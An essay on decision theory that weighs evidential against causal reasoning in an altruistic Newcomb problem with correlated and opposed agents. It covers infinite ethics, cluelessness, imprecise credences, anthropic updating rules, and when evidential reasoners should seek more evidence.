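| 1,025 | 99 | one box | either |
| 0 | 8.8 | one box | both boxes |
| −100 | 0 | either | both boxes |
| −10,000 | −871.2 | both boxes | both boxes |

The stake is zero when D is −100, because a hundred agents with a shift of 1% each are together worth as much as the altruist's own boxes. If D is below −100, EDT recommends two-boxing.

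An altruist with 1% credence in EDT should act against EDT only if D is between −100 and 1,025, where the theories disagree and the stakes under EDT are too small to outweigh her low credence in it. Below −100, both theories recommend taking both boxes, so she has nothing to hedge. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a large majority of opposed agents is therefore not a counterexample to following EDT, and that EDT's higher stakes still determine the decision. But she would have taken both boxes under CDT anyway. Opposed agents matter more to somebody who already accepts EDT, because they can change what she does.

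The upper threshold depends heavily on her credence in EDT. If her credence is 0.1%, D must be above 11,252 for her to one-box. At 10%, three net allies are enough. At 50%, she should one-box even if opposed agents outnumber her allies by 88.

She can rely on a count of the agents only if they all have boxes of the same size and the same shift. Otherwise she has to weight them. For example, a sadist with a thousand sets of boxes subtracts a thousand from D.

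### Does an unknown imbalance raise the stakes?

The altruist doesn't know D, but MacAskill and colleagues think there are many more correlated than anti-correlated agents, so the two groups don't roughly cancel out. They call this a standard inductive inference for anyone with no particular reason to think herself special. They add that someone who remains unconvinced should believe that anti-correlated agents are the large majority, because an even balance would be a "striking coincidence". Either way, the stakes are higher under EDT than under CDT.

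They are right that an even balance is unlikely. Suppose a fair coin flip determined, independently for each of a billion agents, whether that agent counts for or against one-boxing. D would then typically be about 25,000 away from zero, and would have only about a 1.4% chance of landing between −100 and 1,025. The philosopher Greaves uses the same property of random walks in *Cluelessness* to reject the idea that the unforeseen effects of an act will cancel out. Some of them will, but the expected size of the remainder grows with the square root of the number of effects.

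The LessWrong critic who defended an even split replied that this misses the point, because the stakes under EDT depend on what the altruist can infer from her choice. An omniscient observer would know which group is larger, but the altruist doesn't, so she can't infer from the imbalance whether one-boxing is good news.

Suppose she gives even odds to D being one million or minus one million, and her own choice is no evidence about which is true. In the first case, one-boxing is worth about 88,000 lives more than two-boxing, and in the second about 88,000 fewer. The size of D is certain to be one million, but its expected value is zero. EDT's stake is

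0.5 × 88,008.8 − 0.5 × 87,991.2 = 8.8 lives,

exactly what it would be if the distant agents didn't exist. With 1% credence in EDT, she should take both boxes. So the critic is right that a large imbalance doesn't by itself raise the stakes. The authors' argument goes wrong when it moves from "not convinced that allies are the majority" to "should believe that opponents are", since she could simply be unsure.

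But a small change in the critic's odds reverses her result. If she gives odds of 51 to 49 in favour of a positive D, its expected value is 0.51 × 1,000,000 − 0.49 × 1,000,000 = 20,000. EDT's stake rises to about 1,769 lives, and EDT easily outweighs CDT even at 1% credence. Any probability above about 50.05% would be enough. If D were either plus or minus one billion, the threshold would be about 50.00005%.

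The expected value depends on the size of D in each case as well as on the probabilities. If she gives 60% to D being plus one million and 40% to D being minus one and a half million, the expected value is again zero, even though she thinks her allies are probably the majority.

The coincidence therefore has to be in her beliefs rather than in the universe. The distant agents drop out of the decision only if her expected value for D is almost exactly zero. The critic later suspected that hardly anyone would hold such perfectly balanced credences, and any reason to expect D to be positive, such as the rarity of impartial malevolence, would unbalance them. But balanced credences need not be a coincidence, because the evidence sometimes requires them. For example, someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should be exactly 50% confident that it will land heads.

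### When the odds themselves are unclear

Whether the altruist should treat the sign of D like a coin toss depends on which type of ignorance she faces. Greaves distinguishes two types. In one, the possible effects of acting and not acting are precisely analogous. For example, either helping an old lady across the road or not helping her might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century. Greaves argues that we should give these two possibilities equal credence, so they don't affect the expected value of helping.

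This relies on some version of the principle of indifference, according to which we should give equal credence to possibilities when our evidence favours none of them. The principle leads to contradictions if applied without restriction. For example, if we know only that a book's cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a credence of 1/2, while listing n colours gives it 1/n. Greaves thinks some restricted version must be true, although nobody yet knows how to state it.

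The sign of D has the same problem, because it depends on how the altruist divides the possibilities. If she assigns equal probability to "mostly allies" and "mostly opponents", each gets a half. If she splits "mostly opponents" into "mostly evil twins" and "mostly contrarians" and again assigns equal probabilities, "mostly allies" gets only a third. With a million at stake in either direction, her expected value for D would fall from zero to about −333,000.

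Greaves calls the other sort of ignorance complex cluelessness. It arises when we have some reasons to expect one act to have much better unforeseen consequences, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them up. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so no principle of indifference justifies assigning each side a probability of 50%.

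The dispute about opposed agents looks more like the bednets example than the old lady example, because the argument on one side isn't just the reverse of the argument on the other. Natural selection gives evolved minds a reason to prefer happiness to suffering, while malevolent agents may hold more power than their numbers suggest. Not knowing the answer therefore isn't enough to justify either the critic's 50% or a confident figure.

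Greaves explores whether someone in this position should have imprecise credences, meaning a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Suppose the altruist considers any probability from 49% to 51% reasonable for D being plus rather than minus one million. Her expected value for D then ranges from −20,000 to 20,000, and one-boxing's advantage over two-boxing under EDT ranges from about −1,751 to 1,769 lives. If she gives EDT 1% weight and CDT 99%, one-boxing is between 18.5 lives worse than two-boxing and 16.7 lives better.

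What she may do depends on which of three rules she follows:

- On the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set. She may take one box or both.
- On the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the set. Neither choice is permissible.
- On the supervaluational rule, an act's status is indeterminate when the probabilities disagree about it. For each choice, it is indeterminate whether she may make it.

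Greaves finds the third rule the most promising, because it best explains why such decisions are uncomfortable. Under the liberal rule, the altruist would be like Buridan's ass, choosing between two equally good options, and could pick either without worrying. But none of the rules determines how many boxes she should take.

Her position also differs from that of someone who is exactly 50% confident, for whom the distant agents cancel out and CDT's one extra life decides the matter. With a range from 49% to 51%, that life is worth 0.99 after weighting, far too little to settle a disagreement that spans 35 lives. The large numbers that make the Wager powerful also magnify her indecision. With a billion in place of a million, the same range of probabilities puts the expected value of D anywhere from −20 million to 20 million.

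A range gives a definite answer if it lies entirely on one side of the 50.05% threshold. If every reasonable figure is between 50.1% and 52%, for example, she should one-box under all three rules. She can be unsure that most agents are on her side, as long as she is confident that the odds are at least slightly in favour of it.

Greaves is not sure how seriously to take any of this. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has much the same structure, yet most people make these choices without being paralysed. An orthodox Bayesian would say that the altruist should settle on one probability and act on it. But avoiding imprecise credences may not remove the difficulty. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, sketches a treatment without them and still concludes that the standard tools of decision theory cannot handle the problem.

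### Infinitely many agents on both sides

All these calculations assume that D is finite. Treutlein makes a similar assumption in his model of ECL and acknowledges the problem with it, which is that a universe large enough for ECL to matter is most likely infinite. MacAskill and colleagues consider a universe in which every physically possible arrangement of matter occurs infinitely often. The altruist would have infinitely many exact copies there, but presumably also infinitely many evil twins and contrarians, so D would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

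Ordinary addition fails even without opposed agents, because the altruist and all her copies save infinitely many lives whether they all one-box or all two-box. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) warns that several popular moral theories seem to imply that nothing we do makes any ethical difference in an infinite world.

One remedy is a rule called Catching Up, which uses a series of regions around the altruist that grow without limit. One world is better than another if, from some point in the series onwards, every region contains more value in the first world than in the second. With a perfect predictor, each region that contains k copies has 9k more lives saved if everyone one-boxes than if everyone two-boxes, so one-boxing is better.

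We can compare acts by their expected value within each region. As the regions grow, CDT's stake stays the same, because the altruist affects only her own boxes. If the expected value of D keeps growing with the regions, EDT's stake grows without limit and eventually outweighs CDT's, however low her credence in EDT. This happens once the expected value of D passes 1,025 if her credence is 1%, or about 11.4 million if it is one in a million. MacAskill and colleagues note that the two theories would not need a common scale, since any finite exchange rate gives the same result in a large enough region.

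But an infinite universe doesn't settle the earlier dispute. If the altruist thinks D is equally likely to be positive or negative by the same amount in each region, D's expected value is zero in every region, and EDT's stake stays at 8.8 lives no matter how many regions she counts. If her odds of D being positive range from 49% to 51%, the range of possible stakes widens with each region she adds.

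Another weakness of Catching Up is that its verdict depends on where people are. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) illustrates this with two sequences of value over time, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. From the second place onwards, the running total of the first is always one higher, so the first is better according to Catching Up. Yet the first is only a rearrangement of the second, since both contain infinitely many ones and zeros.

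MacAskill and colleagues show that rearranging the agents can also reverse the verdict on one-boxing. In their lifesavers example, each good twin saves ten lives and each contrarian doctor saves one if the altruist one-boxes, and these numbers are swapped if she two-boxes. Going outwards from her, there are two good twins, then one contrarian, and the pattern repeats. Each group of three saves 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 lives if she one-boxes and 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 if she two-boxes, so one-boxing is better with this arrangement.

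If the doctors and their patients are moved so that she finds two contrarians, then one good twin, and so on, each group of three now saves 12 lives if she one-boxes and 21 if she two-boxes. Neither kind will run out, because there are infinitely many of both. After the first few doctors, two-boxing stays ahead, although every patient has the same fate as before.

This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which holds that if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second, then the first is at least as good. Moving people without changing how well off they are therefore leaves a world exactly as good as it was. Call the original worlds O (one-boxing) and T (two-boxing), and the rearranged ones O′ and T′. Pareto implies that O is as good as O′ and T is as good as T′. According to Catching Up, O is better than T, and T′ is better than O′.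 Together, these rankings would make O better than itself.

If all the correlated agents were good twins, the altruist would not need Catching Up, because Pareto alone would favour one-boxing. Assuming the same patients exist either way, infinitely many of them are better off if everyone one-boxes, and none is worse off. With infinitely many opposed agents, infinitely many people are worse off if she one-boxes, so Pareto no longer ranks the two worlds.

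Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues that if we keep Pareto, two worlds are typically incomparable when infinitely many people are better off in the first and infinitely many others are better off in the second. Her argument also assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, that it depends only on the qualities of worlds and not on which particular people live in them, and that for any two worlds there is a qualitatively identical pair with the people swapped around.

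This would affect EDT much more than CDT. On CDT, two-boxing saves one more person and leaves the distant patients as they are, so Pareto still favours it if we ignore later effects. On EDT, the altruist has to compare two worlds, each better for infinitely many people and worse for infinitely many others, so Pareto ranks neither above the other. It is unclear how she could weigh EDT against CDT when only CDT gives a verdict.

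Defenders of the Wager can give up Pareto instead. MacAskill and colleagues conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the Wager. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, explains that a view can imply that increasing the value in every region makes a world better, or that increasing the value for every person does, but not both. He chooses regions because choosing people would leave too many realistic cases incomparable.

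Choosing regions doesn't guarantee an answer, because the result can depend on how quickly the regions grow. Askell discusses a world in which everyone is happy at first, but suffering spreads outwards from a single point. Regions that grow quickly contain mostly people the suffering hasn't reached, while regions that grow slowly contain mostly people who are suffering. She examines a refined rule that requires every steady way of expanding the regions to give the same result. This rule gives no ranking between this world and its mirror image, in which happiness spreads among people who are suffering. If poisoners were displacing doctors in the same way, D might be positive or negative depending on how the altruist drew the regions.

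The choice between people and regions also determines whether it is worth estimating how common opposed agents are. If the altruist ranks worlds by region, the difference between one opposed agent in three and one in a trillion matters a great deal. It hardly matters if she keeps Pareto and accepts Askell's other assumptions, because even one in a trillion leaves infinitely many people worse off.

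## Whether to find out more before deciding

An altruist who can't tell whether her allies outnumber her opponents could investigate before she chooses. The LessWrong critic considered this option in his follow-up post because it seemed to defeat his own objection to the Wager. He had argued that at even odds the distant agents cancel out, so no more is at stake under EDT than under CDT. But any evidence that moves the altruist away from 50% raises the stakes under EDT, whichever way it points, so EDT seems to favour doing research over choosing straight away.

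The critic saw a flaw in this, which is that her evil twins would do the research too.

### How research separates the twins

He assumes that all the twins are exact copies of the altruist, except that the evil ones have reversed values. They all start at 50%, so if she decides to investigate, they all do. Suppose 60% are good and 40% are evil. If everyone investigates competently, the good twins learn that they are in the majority and the evil twins that they are in the minority.

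An evil twin might now decide to take both boxes. He and the other evil twins would lose, but the good twins would also take both boxes, and since there are more of them, he would gain overall. The critic replies that his choice no longer indicates what the good twins will do, because he now has different evidence from them that bears on this choice. He is still correlated only with other evil twins, so he should take one box. The good twins also take one box, as they would have done even if the correlation had survived.

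Everybody therefore one-boxes, although the evil twins would have been better off if everybody had two-boxed. They would have liked to stop the research before it reached a result, but when they decided to start it, they didn't know they were the minority.

The critic argues that even without deliberate research, some stray piece of evidence will eventually tip the altruist one way and her evil twins the other. He suggests that from then on, all the agents correlated with her are good twins, and she should one-box whether or not she is in the majority. If he is right, the Wager that MacAskill and colleagues proposed survives his objection, because her choice is no longer evidence about any evil twins.

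The correlation does seem unable to survive the research intact. If all the twins still expected to choose alike, the good ones would take one box and the evil ones would take both, contradicting that expectation. But some correlation between the camps might remain. Suppose there are 60 good twins and 40 evil ones, and each agent who one-boxes is worth 1 to its own camp and −1 to the other. If the shift within each camp is 1 and the shift between camps has fallen to k, one-boxing is worth 40 − 60k to an evil twin. He should one-box as long as k is below two thirds, so the critic's conclusion doesn't require the correlation between camps to disappear completely. The threshold is lower for a smaller minority. If there is one evil twin for every 99 good ones, he should one-box only if k is below about 1%.

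### Four policies for a hundred agents

The critic's argument covers what the agents will do after the research, but not whether the research was worth doing. The following calculation, which is not in his post, tests whether it was, using the same 100 agents. A policy specifies what an agent does if it finds itself in the majority and what it does if in the minority. The agents are alike before the research, so they all adopt the same policy.

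| Majority takes | Minority takes | Total for the majority | Total for the minority | Expected total if 60% sure of being in the majority | Expected total if 50% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 20 | −20 | 4 | 0 |
| one box | both boxes | 60 | −60 | 12 | 0 |
| both boxes | one box | −40 | 40 | −8 | 0 |
| both boxes | both boxes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents who update on what they learn all take one box, because the majority gains 60 by one-boxing and the minority gains 40, whatever the other group does.

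An updateless agent who is 60% sure of being in the majority would rather have the minority take both boxes. That policy is worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 60 = 12 to her, compared with 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 if everyone one-boxes. But the minority has to make a sacrifice, since its total falls from −20 to −60. Agents who update would refuse to follow the policy once they learned they were in the minority, so they would have to commit to it beforehand.

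At 60%, research is therefore worth nothing to agents who can't commit themselves. They would have one-boxed anyway, and they expect 4 with or without it. If they can commit themselves first, research is worth 8, before any costs.

At 50%, every policy is worth zero, so research can't help. The critic agreed, thinking that the hope of turning out to be in the majority and the fear of turning out to be in the minority would balance. He noticed that even the resources spent on research seem not to matter. If each agent spends resources worth c to its own camp, the majority loses 60c and the minority loses 40c, which is a net loss of 20c by the majority's values and a net gain of 20c by the minority's. At even odds, the expected loss is zero. The critic found this weird, but it follows from assuming that the two camps have exactly opposite values. An altruist with some credence in CDT still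 has a reason not to do the research, since on CDT only the resources she spends herself count.

### Evidence that sorts the camps and evidence that doesn't

The claim that even the slightest evidence is enough holds only for some kinds of evidence. Suppose everyone has the same weak reason to think that doctors (the good twins) outnumber poisoners (the evil twins). Every doctor becomes slightly more confident of being in the majority, and every poisoner slightly less. This separates the two groups perfectly, even if the evidence is misleading about which is larger. Since agents in distant regions can't share an observation, their shared evidence could instead be an argument they each think of, such as the argument that evolution favours minds that prefer happiness to suffering.

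Now suppose that each agent does its own study instead, that each study is right 55% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The agents know that the split is 60 to 40 but not which way. If there are 60 million doctors and 40 million poisoners, about 27 million doctors and 22 million poisoners will get the result "you are in the minority". Suppose an agent is correlated with everyone who got the same result as she did. If her result is correct, she has 22 million allies and 27 million opponents among them, and if it is wrong, these numbers are swapped. Having started at 50%, she is now 55% confident that it is correct, so one-boxing is worth

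0.55 × (−5 million) + 0.45 × 5 million = −0.5 million.

She should take both boxes. With this split, agents who get the result "minority" should one-box only if the studies are right more than 60% of the time, which is the majority's share of the population. When the evidence is this weak, too many of the agents who got the same result are opponents.

The critic saw that bad luck could have this effect, and he asked whether an agent might want to keep researching until all her correlates were good twins. Oesterheld commented under the post that he didn't think this was possible. The critic was unsure what Oesterheld meant, but thought that if he meant the agent could never be certain of having only good twins, more research should still bring her closer to it. The example supports the critic. Among agents who get the result "you are in the majority", poisoners make up about 35% if the studies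 are right 55% of the time, but only about 7% if they are right 90% of the time.

Oesterheld has a better case if he meant that nobody would have a reason to want this. The altruist doesn't prevent any harm by becoming uncorrelated with her evil twins. They still take their boxes, but her own choice no longer gives her evidence about it.

### Whether her own values are evidence

The 60% figure in the table needs a justification, and general arguments about the universe can't justify it for both camps. If evolution favours doctors, a poisoner who knows this should think he is probably in the minority. All 100 agents can be 60% confident only if each treats itself as a random draw from the population.

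The critic included an argument of this sort among his reasons for expecting more good twins than evil ones. Oesterheld replied that it depends on how one updates on one's own existence, and that the version that "works" with EDT basically doesn't support the conclusion that one is in the majority. DiGiovanni distinguishes three such rules in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*:

- Under the self-indication assumption, one favours a possible world in proportion to how many observers in it have one's evidence.
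- Under the self-sampling assumption, with all observers as the reference class, one favours it in proportion to the share of observers who have one's evidence.
- Under the self-sampling assumption with a minimal reference class, one only rules out worlds in which nobody has one's evidence.

If the two camps were equally likely beforehand to be the larger, a doctor who follows either of the first two rules becomes 60% confident that doctors are the majority. Under the minimal rule she stays at 50%, because both worlds contain doctors. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study a solution concept that combines EDT with generalized double halving, a form of the minimal rule.

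The reason to prefer the minimal rule is that EDT combined with the other rules can count the same agents twice. DiGiovanni illustrates this with bets on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday after a coin toss. She wakes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell the two awakenings apart. On Sunday she can take, for example, a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which is worth $1.50 to her in expectation. At each awakening she can take another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

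Under the self-indication assumption, she wakes up two-thirds confident of tails, because tails means twice as many awakenings. As a follower of EDT, she also reasons that if she takes the bet now, she takes it at both awakenings. She therefore values it at

1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 = $1.67

and accepts. But anyone who takes all these bets loses $2 however the coin lands. The second awakening has counted once in her probability and again in what her choice is evidence of. Under the minimal rule she stays at 50%, values the bet at −$3.50 and turns it down.

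A doctor makes the same move if she thinks doctors are probably the majority because there would then be more of them, and also counts the extra doctors as people her choice is evidence about. Updatelessness alone doesn't determine what she should do. She gets the figure of 12 only if she imagines choosing a policy before knowing which camp she will be in, and judges the result by whatever values she ends up with. If she judges by a doctor's values throughout, every policy is worth zero.

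DiGiovanni doesn't accept that the bets refute the combination of EDT with the self-indication assumption. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday to refuse the later bets, she will. If she can't, he sees no reason for her to decide as though it were still Sunday. He also finds it bizarre to adjust one's beliefs about the world to suit one's decision theory or altruism.

He adds that, as he understands it, the proof that EDT with the minimal rule is optimal in advance requires that the agents who act as she does are exactly those with the same evidence, and that she cares about their payoffs as much as her own. An evil twin seems to violate both conditions, because he knows that he is a poisoner, and his gains are her losses. The minimal rule agrees with choosing in advance in the example of 100 agents, but it isn't guaranteed to in every case with evil twins.

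The minimal rule also changes the conclusion about the private studies. Among millions of doctors, some will get each result no matter which camp is larger, so a doctor who gets the result "minority" can't rule out either world. Her credence stays at 50%, and she is indifferent between taking one box and taking both.

### Evidence about the correlation itself

The altruist might also investigate how strongly other agents are correlated with her. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden works out when this is worth doing. He assumes that shifts lie between 0 and 1 and that nobody can predict or observe what anyone else chooses. In his model, agents are correlated only because they may be following similar algorithms.

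If two agents are in the same position, finding out more has the value one would expect. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and each can first pay to press a button that reveals whether their d for each other is 0.5 or 0.1. If the two values are equally likely, the average is 0.3, so always sending the money is worth 0.3 × $3 − $1 = −$0.10, which is worse than never sending it. Sending it only if d is 0.5 is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × $3 − $1) = $0.25, minus the price of the button. Alice should therefore press the button if it costs less than $0.25.

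His results are stranger if the influence runs in a circle. Suppose Alice has a d of 0.5 for Bob, Bob has the same for Carol, and Carol has the same for Alice, while all the shifts in the other direction are zero. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice pays Bob, this is evidence that Bob pays Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. She should instead pay Carol, because this is evidence that Bob pays her, and her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Alice therefore helps Carol, who can influence her in the evidential sense, rather than Bob, whom she can influence.

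This also determines what she should investigate. Suppose that each shift of 0.5 reflects a 50% chance of complete influence and a 50% chance of none, and that she can find out which for $0.10. If she pays only when she influences Bob, he will pay only when he influences Carol, and her expected gain falls to $0.75 − $0.50 − $0.10 = $0.15. If instead she pays only when Carol influences her, Bob will pay only when Alice influences him. She loses nothing by this, because she never expected anything from him when she couldn't influence him, and her expected gain rises to $1.50 − $0.50 − $0.10 = $0.90. So she should find out who can influence her, and needn't care whom she can influence. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it.

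He also shows that evidence of this kind doesn't raise or lower the shift on average. If a piece of evidence e is equally likely whatever Alice does, then

d = P(e) × (d given e) + P(not e) × (d given not e).

This formula also holds for negative shifts because it follows from the rules of probability alone. A d of −0.1 could be the average of +0.2 and −0.4, so an agent who looks slightly anti-correlated may turn out to be a good partner. The case for buying cheap evidence probably still holds too. If the button might reveal a d of −0.4 instead of 0.1, always paying becomes worse, but paying only if d is 0.5 is still worth 25 cents. However, Alice would have to know what counts as the opposite of pressing a button and then acting on the result, which is even less clear than the opposite of a single act.

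The advice for the circle reverses if all three shifts are −0.5, because Alice paying Carol is then evidence that Bob won't pay Alice. If Alice could spend $1 to destroy $3 of Carol's money, doing so would be evidence that Bob won't destroy hers, and EDT would recommend it. But Bob and Carol can reason the same way, and then all three lose their money. It is hard to see how agents who understood this could still believe in the negative shifts.

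Evil twins fit Finnveden's assumptions better than contrarians do, because an evil twin's d is positive and only his v is negative. But they create a different problem, because research can make agents unwilling to carry out a policy they would have agreed to beforehand. In Finnveden's version of this problem, Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, and both would like whoever gains it to help the other. Once they know who has it, that person is no longer willing to help. Similarly, agents who are 60% sure they are in the majority would all accept the policy worth 12, until some of them learned that they were in the minority.

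Finnveden argues that an EDT agent who could choose her successor would want it to act on her correlations rather than its own. In the example, she would want it to keep to the policy even after learning that it is in the minority.

### Preferring not to know

Critics have long complained that EDT favors avoiding bad news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, quote David Lewis's charge that it "commends the ostrich as rational". They think Lewis was right, although Newcomb's problem doesn't show it.

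The LessWrong critic considers a simple version of the complaint, in which Alice could learn of some suffering and then reduce it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 10 people are suffering, and that she can help four of them if she finds out. She should expect five people to suffer if she doesn't look, and 0.5 × 6 = 3 if she does. Her expectation already includes the bad news she might receive, so under EDT she should look. Oesterheld agreed that this follows from ordinary probability theory.

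He noted exceptions, such as a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Suppose the altruist can see the medicine before she chooses, and the predictor is perfect. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because she already knows what they hold. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so she gets one dose. If she doesn't look, she takes only box B and gets ten doses. Finnveden's results don't cover this case because he excludes prediction. He suspects they would need many more caveats if he allowed it.
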